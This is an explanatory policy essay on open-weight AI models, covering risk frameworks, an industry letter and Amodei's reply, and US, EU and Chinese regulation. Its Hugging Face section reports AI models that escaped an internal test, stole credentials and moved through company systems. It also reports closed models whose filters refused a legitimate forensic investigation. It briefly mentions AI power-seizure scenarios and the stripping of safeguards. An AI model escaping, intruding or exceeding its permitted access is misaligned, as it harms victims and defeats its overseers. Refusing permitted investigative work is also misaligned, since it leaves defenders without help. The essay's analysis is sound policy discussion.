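Defenders of the marginal approach reply that society adapts. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, build their advice to developers around this idea. They ask what the model can do, who might misuse it and where people will run it, and then compare the combined danger with what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous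 to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in two years. They also recommend that developers regularly review the accumulated risk from all releases and set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones.

Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, so it also shows how a leading open-weight developer justifies its own releases. Z.ai gave some defenders a head start with GLM-5.3 by letting vetted security partners test it first, then opening access more widely, and publishing the weights last. But Tse and colleagues don't quantify how much risk society can absorb, so two developers could apply the framework to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

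The reply shows that total risk doesn't have to rise, but not that defences are keeping up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little concrete evidence that measures to make society more resilient to AI are effective. Spending on these measures is also small. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting social systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it will fund with that money.

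### The industry letter of July 2026

In July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The letter is dated 24 July, but Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which helps explain why press accounts list different companies. The published list now has more than 250 names, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic.

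The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They say the resulting competition lowers prices for models, chips and cloud services, and that customers keep control of their data and aren't tied to one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to fund shared data, tools and computing power.

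On safety, they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argue that outside scrutiny makes systems safer, as it has with open-source software, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

The comparison with open-source software works only in part. Users install a repaired program because it protects them, but when a developer improves a model's refusals, the people those refusals are meant to stop can keep using the old version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that scrutiny also helps attackers, who can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The comparison is stronger for faults that hurt the user, such as bias or vulnerability to hidden instructions in an email.

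The list of signatories is weak evidence about safety, because some of them, such as Nvidia and Hugging Face, profit from open models. OpenAI and Google also signed but keep their strongest models closed, so signing evidently didn't commit companies to publishing all their models.

### Hugging Face's investigation

The best example of defenders needing an open model came eight days before the letter. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems, taken credentials and moved between several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-based monitoring had helped detect the intrusion. To find out what the agent had done, the company needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

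Hugging Face first sent the material to closed models through their commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company.

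On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test. OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model. The attack therefore didn't depend on public weights, and keeping the research model closed didn't prevent it.

The case shows that filters can delay a legitimate investigation at a critical time and that an open model can solve the problem, but not that only an open model can. A closed developer could offer verified investigators a version with fewer filters, and several American developers already give approved organisations special access to their best hacking models. ORF Middle East objects that only a few hundred organisations have such access and that no one can list in advance who will be attacked next. Faster approval in an emergency might answer much of this objection, but a victim that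 can't send its data to anyone else would still need open weights.

Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. It had the staff and hardware to run a large model within hours, which a small company or a local hospital would lack. It makes its money from open models, so it had reason to publicise this success, though it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The incident also shows a benefit of central control. When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. If a criminal had been running downloaded weights on rented computers, no developer would have had records to check.

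### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He writes that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models, although some critics say the company opposes them all. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses.

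Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may carry more of this risk than closed ones. But he opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models, because legitimate businesses would not carry out such attacks. He would instead require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

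He disagrees with the signatories about who gains more from wide access. He fears that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Software companies can often release a fix within days, but nobody can deliver a vaccine that fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that also found that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

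Amodei concludes that pre-release testing should settle such questions, but tests can settle only part of them. They show what a model can do. The balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly hospitals, governments and software companies respond, which tests of a model don't measure. It is also unclear which models his phrase about dangerous capabilities excludes. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If Amodei's "public good" excludes every model with such abilities, it may soon exclude the best open models.

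Amodei denies that he is trying to protect Anthropic's business. His opposition to a ban on Chinese models supports this denial, because a ban would remove some of the company's cheapest competitors.

### Power, privacy and research

One argument for open weights concerns corporate power rather than attackers. A company that controls a closed model decides what the model will discuss, what it costs and when it is withdrawn. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the power of social media platforms over public speech. If most people come to rely on a few models for information and advice, the companies behind them will decide which answers are acceptable for everyone. With open weights, a school, newspaper or government can decide for itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander describes this as a choice between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

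Open weights spread this power only partly, because few people can run the largest models. Most will still depend on a hosting company, though they can at least choose which one. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the market for AI chips also remains concentrated. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* treats the long-run effect on competition as an open question. Amodei also worries about concentrated power, but mainly in governments, and open weights do little to stop one from secretly building a stronger model.

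Open weights can also help protect privacy, because a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to trust an outside company with patients' records or customers' accounts. Organisations that aren't allowed to send data elsewhere at all often couldn't use an advanced model without open weights.

Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and they need the model to stay the same so that experiments can be repeated. Closed developers regularly retire models, which makes it impossible for outsiders to repeat experiments on them. Safety filters also interfere with some legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people behave online, which have to include abusive messages. AISI, which warns about the dangers of open weights, uses them for some of its own safety research. Researchers can benefit from open weights without every developer publishing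 its strongest model, but research on weaker models may not apply to the ones that matter most.

### Does the lag give society time to prepare?

Alexander is neutral on open weights. He doubts they will be sustainable in the long run but thinks campaigning against them now would waste effort. He considers two dangers separately.

The first is that an AI system might try to seize power from people. He puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones, so dangerous behaviour should appear in closed models first. If closed developers can keep their own models under control, they will have six months to use those models to warn people and help them prepare. Most current estimates put the general lag at two to five months.

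AISI applies similar reasoning to hacking. It describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and found that this time had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The time is useful mainly to defenders who have access to the best closed models, and many don't. It also helps more in some fields than in others, since six months is long enough to repair a web browser many times but, according to Amodei, far too short to prepare for a new biological virus.

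Astral Codex Ten bases its argument about deliberate misuse on politics rather than the lag. Alexander expects governments to do little before the first disaster and a great deal after it. He expects them to act once hacking has caused billions of dollars of damage. Biological attacks have mostly failed, and he expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first slightly worse attack would serve as a warning. The strongest objection, which he acknowledges, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a very large one.

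A ban after a first disaster also wouldn't remove the models people had already downloaded. Waiting for a warning is therefore reasonable only if the models that are public by then can't do something much worse.

### What would settle the disagreement?

The signatories are right about safety only if defenders use open models widely, fix the flaws they find faster than attackers can exploit them, and have no good alternative, such as quick access to less restricted closed models. Amodei is right only if some open models give attackers a lasting advantage that they couldn't get from closed models or ordinary tools, and tests can identify those models before release. Both sides could be right about different subjects. Publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws might do more good than harm after a difficult first few months, while the harm from publishing one that makes a pandemic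 easier to start might always outweigh the good.

Documented misuse hasn't settled whether public weights raise or lower the risk. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which one hacker used AI agents to write the attack code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. An attack like this is evidence against open weights only if the attacker used an open model and couldn't have done as well without one. The hacker who broke into 14 companies used closed models. Google Cloud found that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertise to criminals as an independent model, relies partly on jailbroken commercial services.

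Evidence from the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 points more towards open weights as a source of risk. According to OODA Loop's summary, Chinese state-linked hackers more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating work to AI, and they like DeepSeek's models because they perform well and are easy to customise. But TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model used. The hackers might also have obtained a Chinese company's model even if it had never been published, so it's hard to tell from their attacks how much publication added.

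Developers of closed models can report the misuse they find, but developers of downloaded models mostly can't see it, so a count of known incidents will tend to make open weights look safer than they are. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones. To estimate it, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used and what the attacker would have done without it, and often they can't even identify the model.

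## What do governments require of developers who publish weights?

No federal law in the United States makes a developer test a model or ask permission before publishing its weights. The European Union imposes duties on developers, and the strictest apply to models trained with the most computation. China regulates companies that offer AI services to its public, but has so far let its developers publish a series of powerful models.

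### American policy before 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*), but it didn't rule them out for later models. It advised the government to build up the means to monitor open models and act if the evidence changed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

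Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured publishing weights but put no duty on anyone who publishes them. The administration argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, so America needed leading ones of its own. It left the decision to publish to developers, proposed to help start-ups and universities get computing power, and told the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models.

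### The voluntary testing framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that set up the current arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. By its terms, the order's section on this process does not authorize compulsory licensing of a model's "development, publication, release, or distribution".

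The order does not mention open weights. It defines covered models only by their abilities, so an open-weight model could qualify. Any exemption must come from the framework officials wrote afterwards. An official confirmed in August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The framework's text is still secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for it, and on 30 October the government answered that all 30 records it found were exempt from disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index filed in the case lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement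 the two sides reached in September.

We therefore can't tell from the document itself whether the framework covers open weights. Press accounts report that it doesn't. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that only makers of closed American models with leading hacking abilities would submit them. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) adds that officials told American companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would be spared too. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption. The first two accounts rely on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but they were published within days of the meeting and don't contradict each other, so they are probably right.

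Because the programme is voluntary, an exemption from it removes no legal duty. The exemption still matters because developers of closed models feel pressure to submit to testing before release. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later, and the Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to take two closed models offline. Developers who publish weights feel less of this pressure, even though they can't correct a mistake after release as developers of closed models can.

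The administration has given only part of its reasoning. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that it wants to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. Another, practical reason to leave out Chinese models is that Moonshot has little incentive to volunteer for American tests. The government can still test K3 without Moonshot's cooperation, but only after the weights are public.

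State law goes a little further. California's frontier safety law, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the weights are public. Today's open-weight models probably fall below that threshold. By the 6ND formula, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training text to reach it, ten times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

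Congress may replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside verification. It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

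### American measures against Chinese models

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and distilling American models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that he said Moonshot had copied from Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. The lags Raschka calculated imply that Fable 5 came out around 9 June, about five weeks before K3's launch. That was probably too late to affect most of K3's pretraining, but Moonshot may have had time to collect Fable 5's answers for the last stages of training.

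On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Their advisory imposed no penalty, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over distillation in the summer. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

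The Commerce Department's main trade blacklist, the Entity List, limits what American companies may ship to a listed firm, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading what the firm publishes. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its older name Zhipu, and has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Just Security reports that two American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have built Z.ai's models into their products.

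DeepSeek isn't on the list, although an interagency committee approved adding it in 2025. Officials held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026). On 23 November the department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists all seven companies in that batch, which do not include DeepSeek. The stated reason was a risk that the companies would divert restricted chips, and it was unrelated to publishing weights. Alibaba denies that Apex has ever diverted such chips.

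Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives also want to restrict the use of Chinese models. Their report of 20 November, which The Record covered, recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. The report has no legal force, and the chairs will lose their posts in January, when the Democrats take over the House.

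The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is a milder bill that would support American publishers without requiring them to test anything. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would look for obstacles to the adoption of American open models and remove them where it can. It would also publish assessments of leading models from adversary countries, covering censorship, data security, safeguards against misuse and help with weapons.

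PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 27 August. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, but there is no sign that the full committee has voted on it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* accuses the bill's supporters of a double standard, because the bill promotes American open models while publicising only the risks of foreign ones.

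The U.S. government already has the power to go much further. Just Security points out that the Commerce Department could use its authority over foreign information technology to forbid American companies to host Chinese models or send traffic to Chinese services. In June 2024 the department used this authority to ban the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of products, connected-vehicle technology from Chinese and Russian suppliers. Either kind of rule, applied to Chinese models, would mainly bind cloud companies.

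### The European Union's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks, since August 2025. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough minimum for this category. Nearly every model in the earlier sections is well above that.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the developer is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions don't apply if the model poses "systemic risk".

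| Duty | Open licence | Restrictive licence | Systemic risk, any licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

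To count as open, a licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission's guidelines allow licences to require that users credit the developer and to place narrow, proportionate limits on dangerous uses. They exclude licences that restrict use based on the number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses.

Kimi K3's licence almost certainly fails this test, because large hosts must sign an agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access. Muse Spark Open and Ergo fail for the same reason. gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer pass because they use Apache 2.0. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and don't bind the courts, but a developer that relied on a different reading would be taking a considerable risk.

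### The 10²⁵ presumption

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, or from the 6ND formula. Dividing 10²⁵ by six times the active parameters gives the amount of text at which a model crosses the line:

| Model | Active parameters | Training text needed to reach 10²⁵ |
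| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 327 trillion |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and put it clearly over the threshold. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and if it used even slightly more for K3, then K3 is over too. If Ergo and Muse Spark Open were each trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba's Qwen3 was, Ergo would be over the threshold and Muse Spark Open just under it. The true totals are higher, because computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating artificial training data also counts. gpt-oss-120b is safely below the threshold, since its 2.1 million GPU-hours amount to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran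 at 40% of their top 16-bit speed.

The licence probably makes no difference for K3, because the developer of a model above the threshold has the full set of duties under any licence. The exemption mainly benefits publishers of small and medium-sized models, which developers most often release under Apache 2.0 or MIT anyway.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

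That second power is needed because computation is a poor measure of danger. Distillation and better training methods can make a model more capable with the same amount of computation. Toh and Jain would use a compute threshold only to set a minimum level of control, and would base any further controls on tests of dangerous abilities.

The duties for systemic-risk models fit hosted services better than published weights. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents, though it may never hear about them when others run the model. It must protect the weights from theft, which is pointless once they are public. According to the Act's preamble, compliance is harder after an open release, which makes early notice especially valuable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports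 that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also emphasizes safeguards before release and clear warnings to users.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. So a person who posts a version of K3 without its safeguards wouldn't normally become responsible for it as a provider, though other laws might still apply.

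### What the EU can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

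These powers work well against a company with customers and staff in Europe, such as Meta or Amazon. The Commission might find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese start-up with no European assets. It could still get the start-up's model removed from European clouds and download sites, which would make the model less convenient for businesses to use but would not affect existing copies.

A developer can also try to avoid the Act's scope by excluding Europe in its licence, as Meta did with the Llama 3.2 models that handle images. The guidelines then treat any company that builds the model into a product for the European market as the model's provider. That company would have to document a model it didn't train and, if the model is above the threshold, also assess its systemic risks. Few companies could do this properly without the original developer's help.

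### China

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and cooperation. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against taking this as unconditional support for open weights. Xi went on to say that AI must remain secure and controllable, and the phrase about openness dates back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. The Wire China likewise suggests that open weights have served Beijing well so far but limits may now be necessary.

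China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the Chinese public. Özcan and colleagues describe the rules as mostly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with little on testing for unexpected abilities. The rules set no clear safety standard for a developer to meet before it publishes weights for the rest of the world.

News outlets have also reported talks about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Those talks have not visibly changed what companies do; Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. Webster is sure that Beijing could stop a release by legal or other means, and infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk.

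Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this, because the government already controls the platforms where they would have to organise. A serious cyberattack traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon, seems more likely to change it. Even then, officials might require filtered training data or stronger refusals instead of banning publication. They may also believe they have time, because American developers are some months ahead and would probably run into a new danger first.

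Companies could close their models before the government acts. Alibaba kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed, and Webster thinks the reason was commercial. Observers abroad would find it hard to tell such a decision from one made under official pressure.

### Release in tiers

Some researchers want rules that fall between banning the publication of weights and leaving the choice to developers. Özcan and colleagues propose that the more dangerous a model could be, the more evidence of safety a developer should need before publishing its weights. Most models would stay freely downloadable. Approved researchers could download the riskier ones, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank give vetted scientists access to sensitive records. Others could experiment with those models on controlled computers without getting the weights.

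Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Models for learning would have open weights and be available to everyone. More capable models for research and business would require more identification and monitoring as their abilities grow, though some could still be open. Nobody could freely download models at or near the frontier. A regulator would assess each model's capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier indicated by any of these four factors.

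That last rule would cover far more than the most dangerous models, because Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in the top tier. Developers now advertise even small models as agents, so a model that fits on a laptop could face the same restrictions as K3. To avoid this, a regulator would have to consider a model's ability as well as its autonomy.

Restricted downloads have a further weakness, as the LLaMA leak showed. If one careless approved user leaks the model, it is available to everyone from then on, and the restriction fails completely. Allowing access only on controlled computers avoids this, but it rules out some of the research that makes weights useful.

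### Who would judge?

Developers currently judge their own models, with outside advice if they want it. Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes judge the models instead, with an international standards body publishing the criteria. Özcan and colleagues would also have the institutes do this, working with specialists in biology, chemistry and security.

The institutes' joint assessment of K3 showed that they have the skill to assess models, but they don't always have the independence or the money. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. The same article puts the cost of a well-staffed CAISI at $60 million a year, far less than the cost of training one leading model.

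Cooperation between countries has also become harder. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An international evaluator can't do its job if governments decide which models it may see. China would also be unlikely to accept findings from an American or British body, or the United States from a Chinese one.

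### What evidence would be enough?

Özcan and colleagues point to the British institute's "safety case", in which a developer makes a specific claim about a model's safety, gives evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. For open weights, the claim has to cover modified versions of the model. Toh and Jain agree, and would give the narrowest access to any model whose safeguards people can remove.

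Taken literally, that condition would rule out almost every model above the lowest tier, since every model in the main TamperBench test failed. A developer could more realistically show that its model is not very dangerous even without safeguards. OpenAI tried to do this with its tests of gpt-oss, and the main thing they lacked for a regulator's purposes was a pass mark. A workable rule would need pass marks that the regulator publishes in advance, tests of a version that experts have trained to be harmful, and a chance for outsiders to repeat those tests before the developer releases the weights.

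Even good evidence goes out of date, as the hacking tests of gpt-oss have. If better tools make a hosted model more dangerous, a regulator can move the model to a stricter tier, but it can't do that with published weights. The regulator would have to leave a margin for several years of improvements in those tools, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

### When a comparable model comes out abroad

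An American ban on publishing models above some level of hacking ability would delay attackers only until a Chinese company published such a model. Chinese models currently arrive about three months after the first American models of similar general ability, so if that lag held, the ban would delay attackers by about three months. For a model such as Ergo, the ban might not have delayed them at all, because K3.1 Pro was already public and scored higher on the general index Raschka used.

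The government could then let American developers publish anything no more dangerous than what is already available. This would spare them a pointless disadvantage, but total risk could keep rising, as it can when companies compare their models with rivals'. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, fears instead that American developers will hold back and the world will build on Chinese models, and urges the United States to make safer open models a national priority. Better American models might win over businesses but wouldn't affect criminals, who can choose whichever model helps them most.

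Keeping the rule and barring American companies from hosting the foreign model would protect businesses from its hidden faults, but attackers would run it elsewhere. Just Security proposes testing Chinese models first and basing any restrictions on published results, so that allies could see the reasons and perhaps adopt similar rules. Shared restrictions could shrink the market for a dangerous model and give its developer a commercial reason to be more careful next time.

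Only an agreement that includes China could keep such a model from being published at all, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open weights. The two governments could agree on one narrow limit rather than a whole system of tiers. For example, they could prohibit publishing a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, because such weapons threaten both countries equally. Each side would still need some way to check the other's models before release. A limit on hacking ability would be harder to agree on, because both governments have uses for it.
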